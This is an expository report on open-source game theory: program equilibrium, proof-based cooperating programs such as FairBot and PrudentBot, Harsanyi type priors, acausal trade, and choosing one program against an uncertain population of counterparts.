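# Cooperating with a distribution of possible counterparts instead of one known opponent

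## From one known partner to a population of possible partners

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of its oldest questions is how agents with different goals can cooperate when nobody enforces their agreements. Work since the 1980s has given an answer for agents that can examine each other closely. A computer program that reads its opponent's source code can cooperate on the condition that the opponent cooperates too. Most of these results assume two players who know each other's payoffs, but an agent often knows much less. It may have to choose how to behave before it learns who its counterpart is, or it may never learn this. It then faces a population, meaning a probability distribution over possible counterparts. The distribution can describe real frequencies or only the agent's belief.

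### The dilemma and why defection dominates

The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs, which this report calls the standard payoffs.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

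Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Defection is better by one point either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Uncertainty about the counterpart doesn't change this. If the counterpart cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 2*q* on average and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is always one point more. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

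The calculation assumes that *q* stays the same whichever action the agent picks. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the best-known objection to that assumption to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. On this argument, two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, so they are choosing between 2 each and 1 each, and both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later named this reasoning "superrationality". Decision theorists still disagree about whether similar minds are enough to justify it.

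### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game rather than the players' reasoning. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the text of the other programs and outputs the player's action. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare. Tennenholtz illustrates the game with two programmers deciding whether to give up some private disk space for public use.

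The one-line program that sustains cooperation compares its own text with the counterpart's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, whether a program that always defects or the same program with one extra space, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, which is the definition of a program equilibrium.

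Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when players can read each other's programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a player can always submit a program that ignores what it reads, so every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is preserved in the program game. Open code adds cooperative equilibria but does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

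Tennenholtz extended the trick to any number of players and any finite game. Programs can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The program behind this result contains, as constants, each player's part in the agreed outcome and the punishment for each possible deviator, so whoever writes it has to know everyone's payoffs. Players who do not know what the others value cannot fill in these constants, and the result does not specify what to use instead.

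A more immediate weakness is that two programmers who both want to cooperate end up with mutual defection if they write the same test in slightly different words. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. Barasz and colleagues compared a world full of exact-copy programs to a war between cliques.

### Five programs

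Five programs recur in the literature, most under names that Barasz and colleagues gave them. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. The exact-copy program, which many authors call CliqueBot, is Tennenholtz's, although J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described it earlier. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a mathematical proof that the counterpart cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot and that the counterpart defects against DefectBot.

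The exact-copy program, FairBot and PrudentBot are conditional cooperators. They are also unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a counterpart that defects against them. For FairBot and PrudentBot, this depends on the proof system being sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect this circular dependence to cause an endless regress that ends in mutual defection. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to formal systems strong enough to express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can prove X itself.

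*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this to show that two FairBots cooperate. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. The formal system can verify from the programs' code alone that if a proof of X existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, making X true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of X therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate, without either having to assume that the other is well disposed.

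Whether two such programs cooperate or defect depends on what they try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues study a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart defects. This program sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. The proof is the argument that two copies of FairBot cooperate, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout.

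FairBot as described searches proofs of any length, which no real program could do. Andrew Critch has shown that a version with a length limit still cooperates with a copy of itself once the limit is large enough. How large the limit has to be is an open problem on Levine's list. Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, to check the cooperation result for length-limited programs.

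Because FairBot tests behaviour, it cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some versions that use a different proof system. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, which loses it a point, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. PrudentBot gains that point with its second test. It has to run this test in a slightly stronger proof system, one that assumes the first test's system is consistent, because otherwise it could not cooperate with its own copy. The next table follows from the definitions and shows what the program on the left earns against the program at the top.

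| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact-copy | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend defecting against CooperateBot, which some readers find unkind. A cold virus could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, but it does not. This technically makes it a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma with the host, yet nobody feels bound to repay it by infecting their friends. Many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without responding to anyone's policy.

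Among these five, PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but Barasz and colleagues show that neither it nor any refinement of it can be best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write another program that cooperates with everything except X, and against that opponent X does worse than its rivals. They also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot defects against PrudentBot because of the same caution that protects PrudentBot elsewhere. They argue that opponents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally and that PrudentBot is good enough against the ones an agent might expect to meet. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the population, and an agent needs some view of the population to say which program is best, even when everyone's source code is open.

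### Trading with someone who cannot be met

An agent has the least information about its partner in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot interact benefit each other by each acting on a model of what the other would do. For example, two civilisations might be so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them, yet each might care somewhat about what happens in the other's region and be able to devote some of its own resources to things the other values. If each does so because it expects the other to do likewise, both may be better off, though neither ever finds out whether the other did its part.

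Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes two cases that are easy to confuse. In the first, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself in the next room and meets it after both have decided. In the second, the copy is in another universe and the two never meet. Armstrong uses "fully acausal" only for agents that will have no causal contact in the future either, and notes that traders may not be sure the other exists.

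The standard payoffs fit this kind of trade fairly well. Suppose each agent starts with 1 point, and an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point to give its counterpart 2. Mutual cooperation then yields 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 for each, a lone defector gets 1 + 2 = 3, and a lone cooperator gets 1 − 1 = 0. Each agent's payoff is the sum of separate contributions, one from its own region and one from its counterpart's. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls this property additive separability and bases most of his results on it. The property holds for someone who adds up welfare across all regions, but not for someone who cares about the average welfare of everyone in all regions, because then the value of a favour in one region depends on conditions in the others.

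### Types drawn from a prior

An agent reasoning about a counterpart it cannot observe needs a way to represent what it does not know. The standard method comes from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. One of Harsanyi's examples is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows about its own. Firm 1 has to guess firm 2's costs, what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end.

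Harsanyi replaced this ladder of guesses with a lottery. Before play starts, chance assigns each player a type, which covers everything private to that player that matters to the game: payoffs, resources and beliefs. Both players know the probabilities, but each sees only its own type. Harsanyi also interpreted the same mathematics as describing players who are themselves "drawn at random from certain hypothetical populations" of differing individuals. Under either interpretation, ignorance about the rules of the game becomes ignorance about a chance event that has already happened, which ordinary game theory can handle.

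Here is a small example with two types. A *trading* agent has the standard payoffs. A *self-sufficient* agent also pays 1 point to cooperate but gains nothing from whatever its counterpart does, so it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating in every case. Types tend to go together, as in this joint prior:

| | Counterpart is trading | Counterpart is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is trading | 0.4 | 0.1 |
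| Agent is self-sufficient | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before an agent considers its own type, its prior probability of facing a trading counterpart is 0.5. An agent that knows it is a trading agent should divide 0.4 by (0.4 + 0.1), which gives a posterior probability of 0.8. The same calculation gives a self-sufficient agent a posterior of 0.2.

Suppose trading agents all cooperate and self-sufficient agents all defect. Using its posterior of 0.8, a trading agent then expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 points, more than the 1 point it would get if everyone defected. If it used the prior of 0.5 instead, it would expect exactly 1 point and have no reason to prefer this arrangement.

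The dilemma remains, though. If the trading agent defects while its possible counterparts act as before, it expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other types, and in the only such equilibrium of this game, everyone defects. A prior over types describes what the agent does not know, but it does not link one player's choice to another's.

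In the main version of Harsanyi's construction, the players must also share the same prior. Two firms in one market might come close to that. Treutlein starts from the same assumption for civilisations in separate universes, and acknowledges not knowing how much of the analysis would hold without it.

### What an acausal trader does not know

The only uncertainty in the example was whether the counterpart could gain from trade. A real acausal trader lacks four separate pieces of knowledge, and these gaps cause different kinds of problems.

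An agent may not know whether a counterpart exists. In Harsanyi's model the list of players is fixed and only their types are uncertain, and Treutlein also assumes the number of civilisations is known. A modeller can work around this by adding an "absent" type that does nothing. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with an empty region loses 1 point and gets nothing back, just as it would against DefectBot.

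An acausal trader may not know what its counterpart values, so it has to work out for itself what would count as a favour. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, one action is already labelled "cooperate". Two acausal traders could both be willing to trade, yet each could spend its point on something the other has no use for. Both would then finish with 0, which is worse than if neither had tried.

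An agent may also not know what its counterpart can do, or what the counterpart would gain or lose by doing it. A willing partner with few resources might be able to give only 0.5 points where the standard payoffs have 2, and an agent that cooperated with it would finish with 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, less than it started with. Harsanyi showed that uncertainty about options can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs, because an action that a player cannot take is equivalent, in the game, to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. The counterpart's type can therefore include both its payoffs and its options.

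The last gap is how the counterpart decides, which fits Harsanyi's scheme least well. Harsanyi assumed that every player forms beliefs and maximises its expected payoff, so types differ in what they want and believe but share one method of choosing. But a population of possible trading partners might include agents that act on predictions of others, agents that always cooperate and agents that never consider anyone else. Treutlein tries splitting each type in two, with one half reasoning as the agent does and the other choosing independently of it. When there are many players, the independent half only lowers the weight the agent gives that type.

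The reduction may not be the same for every partner. An agent may be fairly confident that others with its own values also share its way of deciding, but doubt this about those with different values. Its doubts then apply to the partners it could trade with, since agents that want the same things have nothing to exchange.

Source code would help with some of these gaps more than others. If an agent can read another program's code, it knows that the program exists and has the text that determines how it will act. But the agent may not be able to tell from that text what the program's author wanted or how much the author stood to gain.

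### Read at play, or never observed

"Unknown counterpart" can mean two quite different things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Sometimes an agent has to choose its policy before it knows who the counterpart will be, but the policy can read the counterpart's code when the game is played. Suppose the agent submits FairBot. If the counterpart drawn from the population is another FairBot, the program cooperates and earns 2. If the counterpart is DefectBot, the program defects and earns 1, the most that any program can earn against DefectBot. The agent's uncertainty matters when it picks the program, because whether PrudentBot or another program would do better than FairBot depends on the population. That uncertainty is gone by the time the program acts, so one policy can treat different counterparts differently.

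In other cases the agent never observes the counterpart, so it must choose a single action for every counterpart it might face. Cooperating yields 2 if the counterpart cooperates and 0 if it does not. A capable agent could still write out the code of a thousand possible counterparts and prove theorems about each of them. Treutlein describes acausal trade as working through mutual simulation of roughly this kind. But the agent never learns which candidate is real, so it can only average its conclusions about them, weighted by its posterior probabilities.

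Duclaux and colleagues put both cases into one model, using a rule they call a transparency map to set what information each program receives about its counterpart. At one extreme, the program receives the counterpart's exact identity, which gives Tennenholtz's program game with its cooperative equilibria. At the other, it receives the same input whichever program the other player submitted. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing an action in the original game, so the pure equilibria produce the same outcomes as in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

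Their argument depends on deviations that nobody can detect. Suppose both players have submitted programs that cooperate, and one of them swaps in a program that defects but looks the same from outside. The counterpart's input has not changed, so its action cannot change either, and the player who swapped gets 3 points instead of 2. Cooperation fails whenever both players can make such a swap, even if the programs learn something about each other. Partial transparency lies between the extremes, as with a program that others can test with questions but cannot open.

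This result uses the ordinary notion of equilibrium, in which a player considers changing its own program while the counterpart's program stays the same. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose would reject holding the counterpart's program fixed, and proposals such as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) start from that objection. Without some such connection between the two agents' choices, an agent that cannot observe its counterpart scores one point more by defecting, as in the first table.

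In fully acausal trade, an agent never observes its counterpart. The case of a known counterpart is also idealised. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup, followed by the very long computations that even the length-limited programs might need.

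## Choosing one program for a mixed population

A program that reads its counterpart's code can treat each counterpart differently, but the agent still can't choose the best reply to each one separately, because the other programs read code too and some base their choice on how a program treats third parties. If a program defects against CooperateBot to gain the extra point, other programs that read its code may defect against it for that reason. The agent therefore has to weigh a gain in one match against a loss in another by how common each counterpart is.

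PrudentBot already works this way. It cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so it earns 0 against PrudentBot, even though DefectBot is not part of their match.

Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot needs its test to cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a proof-based program looks only at how its counterpart acts toward it. CooperateBot provably cooperates with it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds that proof and provably cooperates as well. The program then has the same information about both counterparts, so it must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it has to check how each of them treats some third program.

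### Adding a protector

Suppose the population also contains a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with CooperateBot. This program, a protector, withholds cooperation from anything that exploits CooperateBot. Two recent works include versions of it. Duclaux and colleagues' TitForTatBot runs its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the result. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies strategies written in plain English, including Chivalry, which treats each counterpart as that counterpart would treat an unconditional cooperator.

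The protector's results against the other programs are easy to check:

- CooperateBot cooperates with its own copy, so it passes the test, and both programs earn 2.
- DefectBot fails the test, and both earn 1.
- The exact-copy program defects against every text except its own. It fails the test and also defects against the protector, so both earn 1.
- FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the protector cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this and cooperates in return, and both earn 2.
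- PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the protector defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore finds no proof that the protector cooperates, and both earn 1.
- A protector cooperates with CooperateBot, so two protectors cooperate with each other and earn 2 each.

The last result doesn't need Löb's theorem. Each protector checks a match against CooperateBot, which has a definite outcome, so the reasoning isn't circular. Duclaux and colleagues verified in Lean that TitForTatBot and a length-limited FairBot cooperate with each other, and that TitForTatBot and a length-limited PrudentBot defect against each other.

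The full table now has six programs. As before, each entry is what the program on the left earns against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact-copy | FairBot | PrudentBot | Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
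| Protector | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot and the protector both cooperate with FairBot and with their own copies, and both defect against DefectBot. But they earn only 1 each when they meet, because they treat CooperateBot differently. Glass found the same conflict between Chivalry and a strategy that refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters, and concluded that two well-intentioned conditional cooperators may still fail to cooperate.

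### When PrudentBot beats FairBot

An agent that must submit one program can compare programs by their average payoff. The average is a weighted sum: multiply the program's payoff against each counterpart by that counterpart's share of the population, then add up the results. Let *x* be the share of CooperateBots and *y* the share of protectors, and let *d*, *e*, *f* and *p* be the shares of DefectBots, exact-copy programs, FairBots and PrudentBots. Reading across the table gives:

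- FairBot: 2*x* + *d* + *e* + 2*f* + 2*p* + 2*y*
- PrudentBot: 3*x* + *d* + *e* + 2*f* + 2*p* + *y*

Subtracting the first from the second leaves *x* − *y*, so PrudentBot beats FairBot exactly when CooperateBots outnumber protectors. If there are no protectors, PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every member of the population, and better against CooperateBots.

A population might have 30% CooperateBots, 20% DefectBots, 10% exact-copy programs, 20% FairBots, 10% PrudentBots and 10% protectors. PrudentBot then averages 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.9, and FairBot averages 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the CooperateBots and protectors swap shares, FairBot still averages 1.7 because it earns 2 against both, but PrudentBot drops to 1.5.

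| Program submitted | 30% CooperateBots, 10% protectors | 10% CooperateBots, 30% protectors |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DefectBot | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Exact-copy | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| FairBot | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| PrudentBot | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Protector | 1.6 | 1.6 |

PrudentBot is the best of the six in the first population and FairBot is the best in the second. The other four shares affect how much PrudentBot and FairBot earn but not which earns more, so an agent can choose correctly between them even if it is very unsure how many DefectBots there are.

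The agent may also be unsure which population it faces. Because the average payoff is a weighted sum, the agent can average each type's share across the populations and then apply the same rule. If it thinks the two populations are equally likely, it expects 20% CooperateBots and 20% protectors, and both programs have an expected payoff of 1.7. If it could find out which population was real before submitting, it would choose PrudentBot in one case and FairBot in the other, which would raise its expected payoff by 0.1 to 1.8.

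### What separate best replies would earn

The choice would be simpler if the agent knew its counterpart in advance. Against CooperateBot alone, any program that defects earns 3. Against a protector alone, a program can also earn 3 by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against the protector. OBot, another program from Duclaux and colleagues, does this to TitForTatBot. It cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot but not with TitForTatBot.

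The payoffs from these separate best replies add up to 3*x* + 3*y*, but no single program can earn this much from the two groups. A program that earns 3 from CooperateBots has to defect against them, and then it can earn at most 1 from protectors. A program that earns 3 from protectors has to cooperate with CooperateBots, so it earns 2 from them. The most any program can earn from the two groups is therefore the larger of 3*x* + *y* and 2*x* + 3*y*.

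In the first population these come to 1.0 and 0.9, and PrudentBot earns the full 1.0. In the second they come to 0.6 and 1.1, and FairBot earns only 0.8. An agent confident of facing the second population could do better than FairBot by writing a program that cooperates with CooperateBot's exact text, defects against the protector's exact text and otherwise behaves like FairBot. That program would average 2.0 against this population.

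This custom program beats PrudentBot whenever *x* is less than 2*y*, a different threshold from the one between PrudentBot and FairBot. A general condition that Glass derived helps explain why. In Glass's game, two players read each other's strategy, then take turns deciding whether to share an endowment or keep it. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator saves the exploiter the cost of sharing, but a protector responds by withholding its own share, so the exploiter loses the benefit of receiving it. Exploitation is therefore worthwhile only if the number of unconditional cooperators per protector is greater than the benefit of receiving a share divided by the cost of giving one. With the payoffs Glass mainly uses, that threshold is about 5.

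With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its counterpart 2, so PrudentBot and the custom program break even at two CooperateBots per protector. Both programs defect against protectors, while FairBot cooperates with them and loses 1 point each time. An agent that switches from FairBot to PrudentBot saves that point but loses the 2 points it would have received from each protector, so the break-even point falls to one CooperateBot per protector.

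The threshold also depends on the payoffs. PrudentBot beats FairBot when *x* times the gain from defecting against a cooperator exceeds *y* times the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in their experiments, which make mutual defection worse than under the standard payoffs, so PrudentBot would need more than two CooperateBots for every protector to beat FairBot.

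The table also assumes that programs can search proofs of any length, which matters for PrudentBot. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and proving that a search fails may take a longer proof than the search covers. The original PrudentBot handles this by running its second test in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version that has the same length limit for both tests and no stronger system. Whether that version cooperates with a length-limited FairBot, or even with its own copy, depends on an unsolved problem about how short a proof of a system's own limited consistency can be.

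If the answer is unfavourable, the length-limited PrudentBot earns the same as DefectBot against each of the six programs. It no longer cooperates with FairBots, so it beats FairBot only when *x* exceeds *y* + *f*. In the first population, it would lose its lead of 0.2, and both programs would average 1.6.

### Why no program is best everywhere

The custom program above does well because its author knew what was in the population. No program, however clever, can do well in every population, because any program X could meet a punisher, a counterpart that cooperates with everything except X.

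The punisher recognises X by its exact text and defects against it, so X earns at most 1. A copy of X with one blank line added can be written to make the same choices as X against every counterpart. The punisher cooperates with this copy, so the copy earns 2 points more than X. It gets 2 instead of 0 if it cooperates, or 3 instead of 1 if it defects. X is therefore not the best program against a population of these punishers.

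Even a rare punisher gives the copy an advantage over X. Suppose everyone else in the population responds only to how a program behaves, not to how it is written, as FairBot, PrudentBot and the protector do. They treat X and its copy alike, so if the punisher makes up a share *z* of the population, the copy scores 2*z* more than X on average.

Duclaux and colleagues include such a punisher, DupocTrollBot, in one of their larger program libraries. It defects against the length-limited FairBot and cooperates with everything else. They also include CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's. CIMCIC takes the same action as the length-limited FairBot against all eight programs in their main library, but against DupocTrollBot, FairBot earns 1 in the standard payoffs and CIMCIC earns at least 2.

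An agent has some reason to discount punishers of this kind. For every program that defects against X alone, someone could write an admirer that cooperates with X alone. Suppose the agent has no idea which texts other authors might single out, and so gives the punisher and the admirer the same probability. Compared with its copy, X loses 2 points to the punisher and gains 2 from the admirer, so the effects cancel and text-matching programs give no reason to prefer one version of a program to another.

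The same argument is weaker for counterparts that respond to behaviour. A protector also has a mirror image, a program that cooperates only with programs that provably defect against CooperateBot. No program can get both to cooperate, so this pair gives a second proof that no program is best against every counterpart, and this proof doesn't depend on matching texts. But an agent has less reason to think that protectors and their mirror images are equally common. Some authors may care what happens to unconditional cooperators, others may think that unconditional cooperation helps exploiters, and the balance between them depends on the population.

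### Optimality among proof-based programs

Barasz and colleagues asked whether a best program exists if the competitors can't match texts. They defined a class of "modal agents", whose action depends only on what they can prove about the counterpart's actions toward them and toward a fixed list of simpler programs. The class includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and the protector, but not the exact-copy program, because it treats two programs differently even when they behave identically. Each match between modal agents has a unique outcome that a computer can work out from the logical formulas, and the team wrote software to check their results this way.

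Even here, they found several obstacles to a useful definition of "best". If two modal agents ever act differently toward some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So a modal agent can always do worse than another because of how some third program responds to them. For example, TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. They saw a parallel with older impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning, who studied games between computing machines that could read each other's code.

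A program that is safe against one class of opponents can still be exploited by programs outside that class. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because no modal agent can distinguish it from FairBot. But a program outside the class can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. Ranking programs only by their results against modal agents would therefore rate JustBot and FairBot equally, even though only FairBot is safe against every opponent.

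Modal agents also have a limited ability to predict, so some cooperative programs are too complicated for them. Barasz and colleagues constructed a series of increasingly slow variants of FairBot. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any variant beyond some point in the series. They only sketch the proof of this result.

A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* considered a simpler case, a variant that cooperates if it can prove that a proof of its counterpart's cooperation exists. No program can exploit this variant. It cooperates with copies of itself and, by the usual argument from Löb's theorem, with FairBot. PrudentBot defects against it, because the system PrudentBot uses for its second test is slightly too weak to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore earns 2 against the variant and PrudentBot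 earns 1.

These variants count against PrudentBot just as protectors do, though nobody designed them to defend CooperateBot. If their share is *w*, PrudentBot beats FairBot only when *x* exceeds *y* + *w*. Strengthening the proof system in the second test could reduce the problem. Barasz and colleagues had already noted that a much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk. But adding further layers of "it is provable that" to the variant defeats any fixed choice of system, so each version of PrudentBot still fails to cooperate with some programs that would have cooperated with it.

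The proof by Barasz and colleagues that PrudentBot is unexploitable covers every counterpart, modal or not. An unexploitable program never earns 0, so it averages at least 1 in any population. But DefectBot has the same guarantee, so unexploitability alone is a weak reason to choose a program. The protector lacks this guarantee, as OBot's success against TitForTatBot shows. Barasz and colleagues left open whether any natural definition of optimality could pick out a best modal agent.

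### What a belief can rule out

An agent can reject some programs without knowing each counterpart's exact share of the population. Given a list of possible counterparts, one program weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against all of them and better against at least one. An agent has a full-support belief over the list if it gives every counterpart a positive probability.

An agent whose belief gives every possible counterpart a positive probability should never submit a weakly dominated program. Glass proves that the dominating program has a higher average payoff, because the difference between the two programs' averages is a weighted sum in which no term is negative and at least one is positive. The same proof works if the better alternative is a random mixture of programs. The proof assumes that the payoff table is correct, including that programs recognise each other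 without error.

The agent can rule out three of the original five programs, because FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot, and PrudentBot weakly dominates DefectBot and FairBot. That leaves PrudentBot and the exact-copy program, which is not weakly dominated because no other program earns 2 against a copy of it. The agent should prefer the exact-copy program only if exact-copy programs outnumber FairBots and PrudentBots combined.

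Once the protector is on the list, PrudentBot no longer dominates FairBot, because it does worse than FairBot against the protector. FairBot is therefore admissible again, meaning that no program on the list weakly dominates it. The protector itself is inadmissible, since FairBot does better against PrudentBot and equally well against every other program on the list. So an agent can have good reason to take protectors into account even if it has no reason to submit one based on payoffs alone.

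Full support alone can't narrow the choice any further. In a finite game, a strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best reply to some full-support belief. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* and other work on dominance rely on this equivalence, which *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) credits to a 1984 paper by Pearce. Each of the three surviving programs should therefore be the best choice in some population that contains all six. The two populations in the earlier table show this for PrudentBot and FairBot. If exact-copy programs make up half the population and the other five programs make up 10% each, the exact-copy program averages 1.7, while FairBot and PrudentBot average 1.4.

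The agent might also assume that other authors avoid weakly dominated programs. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) defines this procedure as repeatedly deleting the dominated strategies from those that remain until nothing changes. In the six-program table, the first round deletes CooperateBot, DefectBot and the protector. FairBot and PrudentBot then earn the same against every remaining program, so the procedure stops without selecting one of them.

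The two rounds also rest on conflicting beliefs. The first round rejects a program because every counterpart on the list has some chance of appearing, while the second treats some of those counterparts as impossible. An agent that still gives CooperateBots and protectors a small probability has to return to comparing *x* with *y*. How far it should expect other authors to reason as it does depends on how the population came about.

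All these results depend on which programs are on the list. If the list contained every possible program, no program would be weakly dominated, not even CooperateBot. For any program X, the list would include one that cooperates with X and defects against everything else. X earns at least 2 against that program and every other program earns at most 1, so no other program, or mixture of other programs, does at least as well as X across the whole list.

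Any program X can therefore be the best choice under some full-support belief. Suppose the agent gives X's admirer a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over all other programs. X then averages at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while any other program averages at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Full support alone doesn't exclude strange beliefs like this one.

Glass therefore treats dominance as relative to a set of plausible strategies. People submitted some of these candidates to the tournaments, and AI models suggested others. Glass reports the conclusions about equilibrium with the candidates and prior that produced them. Adding one strategy to the set can create or remove a dominance relation, as the protector does for FairBot.

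## When cooperators and exploiters can be mistaken for each other

The payoff tables for programs assume that each program reads its counterpart without error. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people can have reason to keep agreements that nobody enforces. He allowed for mistakes in judging others, asking which disposition a person should adopt before meeting anyone if people can often tell who is trustworthy.

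Gauthier compared straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it expects others to do, so it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if, given how likely its counterpart is to cooperate, it expects to earn more by cooperating than it would from mutual defection. Otherwise it defects. Gauthier also required the joint plan to be roughly fair, but Mintoff drops that condition for the simple dilemma in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), because any sensible bargaining procedure would recommend mutual cooperation there.

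If everyone's disposition is visible, a constrained maximiser earns 2 from others of its kind and 1 from straightforward maximisers, while a straightforward maximiser earns 1 from everybody. These payoffs favour constrained maximisation. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 1993) describes how Gauthier set this argument against a rival one for straightforward maximisation. In the rival argument, the chance that others cooperate is fixed, so a defector earns 3 from cooperators instead of 2. Gauthier rejected it because others decide whether to cooperate partly based on the agent's disposition.

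### How good recognition has to be

People are not fully transparent, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out to Gauthier about an earlier version of the argument. Gauthier therefore assumed that they are "translucent", so that others can identify their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty. The calculation needs three numbers:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers among the people the agent might meet.
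- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser that has recognised it, and so gets exploited.

Every other meeting ends in mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser that meets another earns 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + *p* on average. Against a straightforward maximiser it earns 0 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − *q*. Weighting the two cases by how common they are gives

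*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

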